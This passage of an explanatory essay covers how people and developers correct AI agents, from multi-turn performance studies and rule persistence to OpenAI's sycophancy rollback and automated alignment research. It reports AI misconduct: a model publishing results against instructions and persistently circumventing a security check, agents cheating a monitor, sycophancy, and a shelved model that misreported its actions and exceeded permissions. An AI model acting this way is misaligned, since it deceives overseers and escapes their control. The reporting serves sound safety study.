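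The models kept most of their ability. Scores in their best runs fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and built on their own wrong answers. They also gave too little weight to what the user said in the middle of the conversation. Making the models' output less random barely helped.

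An obvious remedy is to repeat the instructions. Laban and colleagues tried this with two models on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction at the start | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
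| One piece per turn, with everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half the loss. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it was given the list in a single message in a clean conversation, but 76.6 when it was given essentially the same list in a conversation that already contained its own attempts. This is the best reason for the seller to restart, because a new message adds correct information but doesn't remove the wrong answers above it.

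Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to collect their requirements into one instruction and try again in a new conversation. They suggest asking the model to compile the requirements. The seller should check the model's list against what she wrote, since the list may include an earlier misreading.

In these simulations, however, the user only added to the request and never said that an answer was wrong. Real corrections might work better because they point to the mistake, or worse because real users contradict themselves. The effect disappeared in a translation test, where the models could translate each new pair of sentences separately. An agent answering unrelated questions from several buyers may therefore be affected much less than one revising a single plan.

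### Do newer models still get lost?

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) adapted 75 difficult coding tasks so that a simulated developer starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and reveals the requirements over several turns. It modelled this developer on the most common type of user in *SWE-chat*, someone who knows what they want and corrects details until they get it. The same tests were used to check the final code in both the original and adapted versions of each task.

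| Model | All requirements at the start | Requirements over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks, at more than twice the cost. By the end, they had addressed over 90% of the requirements on average, according to a model that scored their code, so finding out what the user wanted wasn't their main difficulty. A model also classified the causes of 287 failed runs. About a third were forgotten requirements, and about a third were technical mistakes.

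Part of the fall may come from the test itself, since about 12% of the assigned causes were requirements that the simulated developer never mentioned. When Raghavendra and colleagues used a more forthcoming developer, who needed about half as many messages, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 still solved only 29.3% of the tasks. The number of turns therefore can't explain the whole difference. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 20.2% to 34.3% for Opus 4.8 over several turns.

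Other recent tests suggest that the problem varies by model. In *FronTalk* (2026), which tests website building, some models did better when given instructions over several turns and others when given everything at once. Models also often overwrote earlier work when asked to add a feature. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an old price after a user had revised it several times, which could easily happen in a camera sale. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) calls this kind of error "mentioned-as-in-effect confusion", and it closely resembles the intent drift that Zhang and colleagues studied. Restarting avoids it if the seller leaves the old instruction out of the new conversation.

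Training can also reduce this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training models to wait until they have enough information, and then to answer as they would if they had received it all at once. Accuracy on the split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also among the original 15. According to the paper, this training can largely fix underspecification, the simplest cause of the problem. But a user can't retrain her agent in the middle of a sale.

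### Correcting one part of a plan

Restarting throws away good work along with the bad. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, describe a system that keeps the good work. Plover operates ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard, and it displays its plan as a list of steps. At time t, the plan P consists of the completed steps C and the pending steps U:

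P_t = (C_t, U_t)

A correction may change the pending steps, but the completed ones have to stay as they are:

C_{t+1} = C_t

In Plover, the user can edit a step, type an instruction, or draw on a screenshot to show the agent which button she meant. Plover then proposes a revised plan beside the current one, and she approves it before the agent continues. Plover also stops and suggests a repair when it detects that its repeated actions aren't changing anything on the screen.

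To test this, Venkatesan and colleagues chose 38 tasks that an earlier agent had reportedly failed. Running alone, Plover partly completed 10 and failed 16. The first author then reran those 26 and corrected the agent along the way. This time Plover fully completed 17 and partly completed 6, with an average of 2.04 interventions per task. Most interventions, such as telling the agent to use the dropdown on the left, took less than half a minute.

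These results show that an expert who knows the system can rescue many failed tasks with small corrections. Venkatesan and colleagues call this an upper bound, not an estimate of what typical users would achieve. The study also lacks a comparison in which Plover retried the 26 tasks without help. Plover might have completed some of them on a second attempt, since it had completed 12 of the 38 supposedly failed tasks without help.

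Small corrections worked when the mistake was in one place, such as a wrong cell or a misunderstood dialog box, but they worked badly when a poor initial plan had led to errors in the steps that depended on it. There were four such cases, and they accounted for two of the three tasks that nobody could rescue. In those cases the user needed to intervene during planning or start again.

Plover's rule also doesn't undo the effects of completed steps outside the computer. Keeping those steps in the plan preserves an accurate history, but if one of them was a promise to a buyer, revising the rest of the plan doesn't withdraw the promise.

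### Which to choose

The seller should correct the agent in place when she can say where the error is and the rest of its work is worth keeping. If the agent has quoted one buyer the wrong price but handled five others well, a restart would make her explain all six conversations again to fix one message.

She should restart when wrong assumptions run through the record. Perhaps the agent decided early on that speed matters most, and has since lowered prices, skipped questions about buyers and offered to post the camera. She could correct each of these, but the record would still contain many earlier actions that conflict with her corrections. A method such as Loci can remove a wrong reading without a full restart, if the agent keeps its readings as separate items. A clear correction that has already failed is also a good sign that she should restart. In one *SWE-chat* session, an agent kept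 changing the wrong setting of an animation despite the developer's repeated corrections.

She should take over when explaining the job would take more effort than doing it. This is often true near the end of a task, or when she is relying on a feel for the other person that she can't easily put into words.

A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows how these rules work. Correcting the agent and checking its response takes 4 minutes, and restarting takes 10. She needs 25 minutes to finish the sale herself, or 2 if only one message is left to write. Corrections and restarts each fail 10% of the time, except that corrections fail 70% of the time when wrong assumptions appear throughout the record. If either fails, she finishes the sale herself.

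| Situation | Correct in place | Restart | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong reply, and nothing depends on it | 4 + 0.1 × 25 = 6.5 | 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 12.5 | 25 |
| A wrong assumption behind most replies | 4 + 0.7 × 25 = 21.5 | 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 12.5 | 25 |
| One message left to write | 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.2 | 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 10.2 | 2 |

With 25 minutes of work left, correcting the agent in place is better than restarting if the correction has at least about a two in three chance of working. But this calculation includes only her time. If a failed correction could lead the agent to make another promise in her name, she should require a higher chance, or approve every message until she trusts the agent again.

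A restart won't fix every failure. If the agent understood an instruction but didn't follow it, a fresh copy may not follow it either, and she needs to block the action instead. A fresh copy also has no record of the buyers who are still waiting, so her new instructions should include every open offer, every promise already made and her current rules.

A user can take over only part of the work. In *SWE-chat*, sessions where the developer and the agent both wrote code cost a median of $0.92 per 100 lines kept, compared with $2.71 when the agent wrote virtually all of it. The tasks may have differed, so sharing the work may not explain the lower cost. If the seller handles one buyer herself, she has to tell the agent what she agreed to. Even Plover, which records every correction to its plan, doesn't yet record what the user does by hand.

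### A weak correction and a strong one

The visit at 9 p.m. affects one buyer, and the agent has dealt sensibly with the others. The seller therefore takes over the conversation with that buyer and corrects the agent in place for the rest. A weak correction would be:

> That's not what I wanted. Please be more careful with strangers.

The agent could take this to mean almost anything. Every buyer is a stranger, so it might stop arranging meetings altogether, or apologise and give the next buyer her address with a polite warning. A stronger correction would be:

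> You gave the $310 buyer my home address and agreed that he could come at 9 p.m. I hadn't told you not to, but from now on, never give anyone my address without asking me first. Suggest the café by the station, during the day, because I want to hand the camera over somewhere I feel safe. My price and your conversations with other buyers stay as they are. I will write to this buyer myself, so don't message him. Before you write to anyone else, tell me how you would answer a buyer who can only collect after work, and one who wants to meet at the library at noon.

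She identifies the action that went wrong and admits that the instructions had a gap, so the agent has no reason to look for a rule it broke. She then gives the new rule and something to do instead. Her reason for the rule helps the agent handle places she hasn't listed, such as the library. She also says what should stay the same, because agents can overwrite good work when they make a change.

The two questions at the end test whether the correction worked. For the buyer who can only collect after work, the agent should suggest another day or ask her. If it offers her address again, the correction has failed. The agent should accept the library, which is public and open at noon. If it refuses, it has made the new rule too strict. After either mistake, she should stop correcting it and give her table of cases, including the new rule, to a fresh copy.

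## Making a correction last

The seller's agent now suggests the café instead of giving out her address. But she made that correction in one conversation, and next month she will start a new one to sell her tripod. *MindMemOS* (2026), a paper on a memory system for agents, points out that people usually correct the agent while it works, without asking it to remember anything. Such corrections easily disappear when the session ends.

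For a correction to last, somebody has to recognise it as a correction, decide which later cases it covers, store it, and retrieve it when such a case arises. The agent then has to follow it, and somebody has to withdraw it when it no longer applies. *Decision Context* (2026) gives an example of a correction that could go unrecognised because it sounds like a passing remark. A user says, "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts".

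### Where to keep it

| Place | Failures it suits | Who can inspect it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A gap, a misreading or a mistaken instruction that will matter again | Anyone who can open the instructions | Edit or delete the line |
| Stored example | A standard that is hard to put into words, such as tone | Anyone can read the example, but not what the agent takes from it | Delete the example |
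| Agent's memory | A minor preference, where a mistake does little harm | The user, if the product displays it | Edit the stored entry |
| Changed permission | An ignored instruction, or an action she couldn't undo | The account's owner | Restore the permission |
| Automatic check | A breach that software can recognise, such as a price below $300 | Whoever can read the check | Switch it off |

The first three places depend on the agent's cooperation, so they are a poor remedy for an ignored instruction.

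A stored example should show what the agent ought to do. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models after a software command failed. Keeping the failed command and its error message in the record made every model more likely to write the same command again. The models' most likely output repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Larger models may do better, but a collection of past mistakes is still a risky way to teach an agent.

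### Turning a reaction into a rule

*ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) is an early tool for people who dislike a result but can't yet write a rule against it. It shows three possible replies from a chatbot at each turn, and the user can praise, criticise or rewrite any of them. A language model turns that reaction into a rule and adds it to the chatbot's instructions. One participant mentioned a week in Japan to a holiday bot, which immediately produced a full itinerary. She complained that it had ignored her interests, and the tool wrote a rule to ask about interests first.

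Fourteen professionals spent 20 minutes with this tool and 20 with a plain version. They wrote an average of 6.8 rules with the tool and 4.4 with the plain version. They found the work easier with the tool and felt that the rules guided the bot better, but the study didn't separately measure whether the bot obeyed them.

*DoubleAgents* applies a similar idea to an agent that organises seminars by email. If a speaker asks to present over Zoom and no policy covers this, the agent stops and asks the organiser. She types "Zoom is allowed", and the system saves her answer as a policy for later speakers. It also summarises her edits to its drafts and uses them in later drafts. She can read, change or delete any policy.

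A saved policy helps only if the system finds it at the right moment. In a test on 30 situations, the system's choice of policies had an F1 score of 0.27 out of 1 when it had only details of the speakers and dates, and 0.70 when it also had a summary of progress so far. Even with the summary, the system missed some relevant policies or chose irrelevant ones, so a saved correction can have no effect.

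### Whether agents follow stored rules

Most of the evidence comes from coding, where developers keep rules in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that these files change agents' behaviour. Agents used one package manager 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. The files raised costs by about a fifth without significantly changing how many tasks the agents solved. That is a good reason to keep the files short, but corrections still belong in them, because a developer who writes "use this tool" wants to change how the agent works, even if it would have finished the task anyway.

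*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) is less encouraging. It compared 2,053 written instructions with code that agents had submitted to real projects, and found average compliance of 59.8%. Agents tended to follow an instruction either every time or never, so the average is a poor predictor of whether they will follow a particular rule, and the seller has to test hers.

Agents may ignore the rules a disappointed user most wants them to follow. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' rules about AI-written code. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but without help, none ever followed a rule to refuse the work or hand it off. They failed partly because they rarely opened the policy file. But even when the researchers quoted the prohibition word for word, three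 agents never refused, and the fourth refused 10% of the time.

The rule "Ask me before you phone anyone" also requires restraint. The seller's agent may do better than these agents because it only has to wait for an answer, while they had to give up the task. But the seller shouldn't assume that writing the rule down is enough.

*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes rules harder for an agent to skip. Zoro attaches each rule to the relevant step of the agent's plan. If the user marks a rule as strict, the agent can't complete the step until it submits evidence that it followed the rule. The user can also require the agent to run a test. In one example, an agent changes a database and tries to move on without updating the existing records. Zoro rejects the command and names the rule that still needs evidence.

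The researchers ran nine programming tasks under four conditions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent followed 51% of the rules when they were only in a file, 68% when Zoro also attached them to the plan, and 80% when the agent had to supply evidence too. Compliance rose most for rules about conduct, such as asking before a destructive action, from 35% to 87%. Agents can evidently learn to stop and ask if they have no other way to continue.

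Zoro processed about four times as much text as ordinary coding, and each task ran only once under each condition. The evidence also comes from the agent itself, so Ma and colleagues warn that users may trust it too much. An independent check avoids this problem when software can recognise the breach. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a system that turns written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

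### Rules that are too wide, in conflict or out of date

A single failure doesn't show how broadly a correction should apply. The organiser who typed "Zoom is allowed" may have meant to make an exception for one professor, but the system turned it into a policy for everybody. One Zoro user had a rule against exposing personal information, and the agent also left out customer ID numbers, so she had to list what counted as personal.

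Praise can also produce a rule that is too narrow. A *ConstitutionMaker* participant liked that a holiday bot had asked about his budget, so the tool wrote a rule to ask about budgets before suggesting holidays. The bot then asked only about budgets, although it had been gathering information well without any rule.

An agent's memory can also drop a limit that the user stated clearly. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agents stored from earlier conversations. One kept the limits on only 4–11% of the stored proposals that had them. If the seller says "you can post this one", such an agent might remember that she is happy to post things. Long and Chilton suggest the agent should ask before it makes a choice permanent. For example, when a traveller accepts a distant airport to save $100, it could ask whether to apply the same trade-off to future trips.

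Conflicts become more likely as rules accumulate. One person testing the holiday bot wanted more hotels and wrote a rule to give at least ten recommendations. Later he wanted a decisive answer and wrote a rule to give only one. The bot alternated between the two. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, or 45 for ten rules and 1,225 for fifty. Petridis and colleagues suggest having a language model compare the pairs. Zoro can merge duplicate rules but doesn't yet resolve contradictions. The seller can prevent the worst conflicts by stating priorities, for example that asking her matters more than replying to a buyer within the hour.

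A rule can also stay in place after the reason for it is gone. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that Xu and Wu found two coding agents followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the actual code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The seller could write the reason beside each rule and tell her agent to check with her when that reason no longer holds. For example, if she requires buyers to pay for insurance and the marketplace starts insuring every parcel, the agent should ask her whether to keep the rule.

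Outdated memories are harder to remove than outdated rules. One of the agents in the memory study kept the old value in 27–47% of cases after the user revised it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) compared ways of dealing with a bad memory. Telling one agent to retract it reduced later failures on similar questions only from 36.3% to 33.6%, while editing the stored entry reduced them to 30.3%. Giving the agent a strong instruction before it saved anything worked about as well as editing afterwards. The seller should check what the agent has saved soon after she corrects it, and edit the entry herself if she can.

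### Two rules about phone calls

Suppose the agent phoned someone interested in the camera and promised him a spare battery, and the seller found out only at the handover. She considers two rules: "Never take phone calls" and "Ask me before any conversation I can't read". The table shows what happens when each rule is applied literally to three later sales.

| Later sale | "Never take phone calls" | "Ask me before any conversation I can't read" | What she wants |
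|---|---|---|---|
| Tripod: a buyer wants to move to a messaging app she doesn't have | The agent moves to the app | The agent asks her | To be asked |
| Lens: a buyer who finds typing difficult wants a call, and the marketplace will send her a transcript | The agent refuses and loses the buyer | The agent takes the call | The call |
| Flash: a buyer can't find the café and wants to phone while she is in a meeting | The agent sends directions in the chat | The agent waits for her answer, and the buyer goes home | Directions in the chat |

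The ban on phone calls gives the right result once, and the other rule does so twice. The ban is about phones, but what she wants, as in her table of cases, is a record. The better rule still needs an instruction for when she is busy:

> Ask me before any conversation that won't leave a written record I can read, because I need to know what you have promised. While you wait for my answer, keep helping the buyer in the chat.

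This version may be harder to enforce. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) found that agents followed conditional rules less often than direct orders or rules that came with an explanation. Her rule is conditional, though it also includes a reason. She can make it more reliable by disconnecting the agent from her phone service and allowing individual calls when the agent asks. She would still need the written rule for messaging apps.

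### Checking the correction

The seller should test the new rule on a copy of the agent, using three kinds of case:

- The case that failed. The same buyer asks to phone, and the agent should ask her first.
- Near variants. One buyer suggests an unfamiliar app, and another suggests a call with a transcript. The agent should ask about the app but not about the call.
- Cases that used to go well. A local buyer offers $310 and wants to meet at the café at noon. The agent should deal with him as it did before.

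People easily forget the cases that used to go well, because nobody has complained about them. *Decision Context* warns that a rule applied in the wrong place can make an agent do worse than one with no memory. It recommends that stored guidance have no effect unless something needs to change.

One successful rerun is weak evidence that a correction will last. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) gave agents the same tasks again after they had repaired a mistake. Only 52.4% of an ordinary agent's repairs held through a second attempt, and 42.9% through a third. When the agent saved a lesson from each repair, the figures rose to 76.9% and 67.3%, but about a third of the repairs still didn't last, even though the tasks were identical.

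A change in behaviour doesn't prove that the agent learned the right lesson either. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) found that reminding a coding agent of a failed attempt made it more likely to edit the program, but no better at choosing where to edit. The seller's agent might similarly start asking her about everything. It would then pass the test on the failed case, and only the other cases would reveal the problem.

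Zoro's users had more success with refining rules after seeing them fail. Twelve people each did two programming tasks and reused 56 rules in total. The agent misapplied 13 of these in the first task, and after the users refined them, it applied 12 of them correctly in the second. But the second task was different, and nobody tested the unrefined rules on it, so some might have worked without the changes.

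### Handing authority back

If the correction passes these tests, the seller can give the agent more freedom, starting with small tasks she could undo. At first it drafts replies and she sends them. Then it answers buyers alone but can't accept offers. Later it can sell things worth less than $50, with the handover at the café. She should expand each kind of authority separately, since an agent that handles phone requests well may still be careless about prices. If it breaks a rule, she can withdraw only the authority involved.

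People seem to delegate more as they watch an agent succeed. Ten people used DoubleAgents in simulations over two days, and their comfort with letting it write and send emails rose from roughly 3 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Their comfort didn't change significantly for emails asking a speaker for clarification, which need more judgment. Some Zoro users stopped demanding evidence for a rule once they had seen the agent follow it. One success is a weak reason to stop checking, because many repairs failed on later attempts.

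Neither study deliberately made an agent fail and then measured how trust recovered, so they can't show how much authority people give back after an error, or whether it is the right amount. Long and Chilton argue that trust should match what the agent can do, so more trust and less checking aren't improvements in themselves. In one of their examples, a traveller expects an agent to remember her airport preference when it can't reliably do so. They suggest the agent tell her when a preference applies only to the current booking. The seller likewise needs to know whether her agent has saved the phone rule before she relies on it.

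How much evidence she needs depends on what she is handing over. Suppose the agent would break the phone rule one time in ten. It would still pass ten tests in a row about 35% of the time, and she would need 29 straight passes to bring that chance below 5%. Only sales in which someone suggests a call or another app count as tests.

For expensive items, it makes more sense for her to keep approving sales herself, because she may never have enough evidence to stop. If approving a sale takes a minute of her time, worth 50 cents, and would prevent a $300 loss, it is worth doing whenever the chance of that loss is above one in 600. She would need about 1,800 tests without a failure to be reasonably confident that the risk was lower.

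## How developers recover when a model or product is misaligned

The seller can make her correction last by writing a rule and changing a permission. If thousands of customers complain that their agents agreed to post things, the company that makes her agent has a harder problem. It can follow the same steps, but it has to choose a default for people who want different things. OpenAI accepted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit all of ChatGPT's users, who then numbered 500 million a week.

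Approval figures can hide how differently an agent affects its users. Suppose 1,000 sellers use an agent that accepts distant offers without asking. It earns 700 of them an extra $20 each and costs the other 300 $60 each. Seventy per cent of sellers would approve of it, but together they lose 300 × $60 − 700 × $20 = $4,000. If the agent asks first, the 300 can decline, and the sellers together gain $13,000 after subtracting $1 each for the time spent answering.

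A developer can edit the system prompt (the standing instructions added to every conversation) in minutes. But much of a model's behaviour comes from training, where a change meant to improve one thing can alter others. Unlike the seller, who can't go back to before her agent made a promise, the developer can usually restore the previous version.

The developer's tests may also miss problems if the same people write the specification and the tests, because any situation they never considered will be missing from both. Their standards may shift as they read the results. Tests can also miss rare failures. If a failure happens in one conversation in 100,000, testing 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, but 500 million users with one conversation each would encounter it about 5,000 times.

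### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two reports on the episode, describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations about hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

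During the relevant stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI says the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Its early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

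A small calculation shows how this can happen. The numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI's reports don't include the real weights. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has weight w, the total reward is:

R = w × primary + (1 − w) × feedback

The honest reply wins as long as w is above two thirds. Starting from 0.8, a change that lowers w to 0.7 does no visible harm, and neither would another change of the same size. Together they lower w to 0.6, and the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Testing each change separately would miss this. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before launch, with these results:

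| Evidence before launch | What it indicated | How it affected the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluations of skills and behaviour | Generally good | Favoured launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model | Favoured launch, and decided the matter |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | Outweighed by the user trial |
| Evaluation for sycophancy | None in the launch process | None |

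OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it, but the launch tests didn't cover it. OpenAI also knew that testers were uneasy, but it gave this evidence too little weight and later called the launch "the wrong call".

OpenAI contained the problem quickly. After two days of monitoring, it changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A rollback also removes whatever the update had improved, but that loss is minor compared with leaving a harmful model running while engineers look for the cause.

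OpenAI's first report mainly said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called that report "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. He could judge how complete the second report's explanation was, but not whether the reward signals had really interacted as it described.

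### Correcting the process as well as the behaviour

In *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977), Chris Argyris distinguished two kinds of correction. A thermostat set to 68 degrees turns the heating on when the room gets colder than that. Argyris called this single-loop learning because it corrects the error without changing the rule. Asking whether 68 degrees is the right setting would be double-loop learning.

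Changing the system prompt and restoring the old model were single-loop corrections. They made ChatGPT flatter people less, but the same launch process could have approved another bad update. OpenAI also decided to add sycophancy tests to that process. This goes a little further, although a developer who only adds a test after each failure is testing only for problems that have already happened.

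The double-loop change concerned which evidence should take priority. OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is someone's judgment. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. It promised users a choice of personalities to address the problem of a single default.

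These were promises, and outsiders couldn't watch the meetings where OpenAI would keep or break them. Better evidence would be OpenAI holding back a later model because of its behaviour, even though the model was better in other ways.

### Pausing a long-running model

OpenAI's next well-documented recovery came before any customer had the model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. When staff used it under monitoring, it did things that the existing evaluations hadn't caught.

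In one internal test, the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public competition. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the competition's instructions instead and submitted them publicly on GitHub, despite restrictions meant to prevent outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model.

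In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on, and kept trying after a security check blocked it. It told the user that it was getting around the check. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking one action at a time wasn't enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The seller's agent could cause the same problem by telling a buyer the seller's street on Monday, the colour of her door on Tuesday and when she gets home on Wednesday.

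OpenAI paused internal use and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to remember them for longer. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause the session for the user to examine what happened and decide whether to continue. The training corrects the model, while the monitor and new evaluations also correct the process that had allowed the failures.

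Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the rest were of low severity, but it gave no counts. The model doesn't always attempt the same thing in a replay, so chance may account for some of the improvement. In one of the actions rated low severity, the model tried to stop every process it could on a machine and failed only because the command timed out. A rating based on what the model attempted might have been higher.

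OpenAI then restored limited internal access under monitoring and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI, since outsiders could see only the GitHub submission. The reported result also covers only one deployment, and Free Press Journal reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that two OpenAI models breached the developer platform Hugging Face that summer.

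The independent evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research have since examined OpenAI's internal safeguards more broadly. In a pilot review, they found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

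### Automating the repair of known failures

Once developers can measure a failure, they may be able to automate much of the work of reducing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure in smaller models:

- sycophancy
- deception
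- hallucination
- concealing uncertainty
- social bias
- privacy violations
- power seeking
- reward hacking, or exploiting a proxy for the goal
- jailbreaks, or complying with a harmful request in disguise
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The rules barred agents from using test data or copying answers from a stronger model, and another model checked their code for violations.

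Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. For benchmark b, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (optimum_b − baseline_b)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark has closed 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, of the gap to the maximum score of 1. The researchers combined these percentages across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. A method that closes 75% of the gap on one benchmark and 12% on another gets a combined score of 30%, while an ordinary average would give 43.5%. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

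Anthropic, where much of the work took place, reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the methods did more than prepare models for particular tests, but it comes from the researchers themselves, who have published their code and benchmarks for others to check.

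A monitor confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of those attempts became a reported result. However, the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do so.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method, and the team then implemented it and trained the model three times. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

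Both the paper and Anthropic's summary caution against treating this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see how their ideas performed and try again, while the humans couldn't. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top one would be expected to score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The human researchers also may not have been the strongest available.

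The same caution applies to Anthropic's most striking figures. On deception, its agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure averages six people's proposals, while the agents' figure averages their best results across several runs. Anthropic also says Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

In a separate comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests the agents didn't need experts to point them towards a method. But people had already chosen the failures and assembled the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues expect people to keep doing both while agents search for methods.

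Anthropic also tried the approach on one of its own models. Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on these examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimised for the same audit that produced this score, so the released model's extra training may have improved it in ways the audit doesn't measure.

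### Failures nobody has measured

Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title limits the claim to failures that researchers can already describe and measure. Sycophancy is one of them, so agents like these might have reduced it in GPT-4o if OpenAI had asked them to. But OpenAI's launch process didn't measure sycophancy, so the agents would have had no score to improve.

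Reducing a known failure is therefore little evidence about unknown ones. Even for known failures, agents needed varied tests to succeed, because the methods they developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise. The unseen benchmarks tested the same failures in new ways, which is much easier than finding a new kind of failure. A more informative experiment would have agents work on nine failures and then measure the tenth. The tenth might get worse, since Chen and colleagues point out that mitigating one failure can aggravate another.

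Researchers have proposed training a model to forecast new failures from those of earlier models, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. OpenAI did something like the second when it built evaluations from incidents involving its long-running model, though someone had to notice those incidents first.

If automated alignment research fails to find a solution, developers at least know that they have failed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the outcome could be worse, because the research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect, leaving developers confident in a model that is still misaligned. Good benchmark results could contribute to that confidence, just as good evaluations and a popular user trial did in April 2025.

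### Deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex the following month. The model could handle complex tasks with less human help, but in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in both areas.

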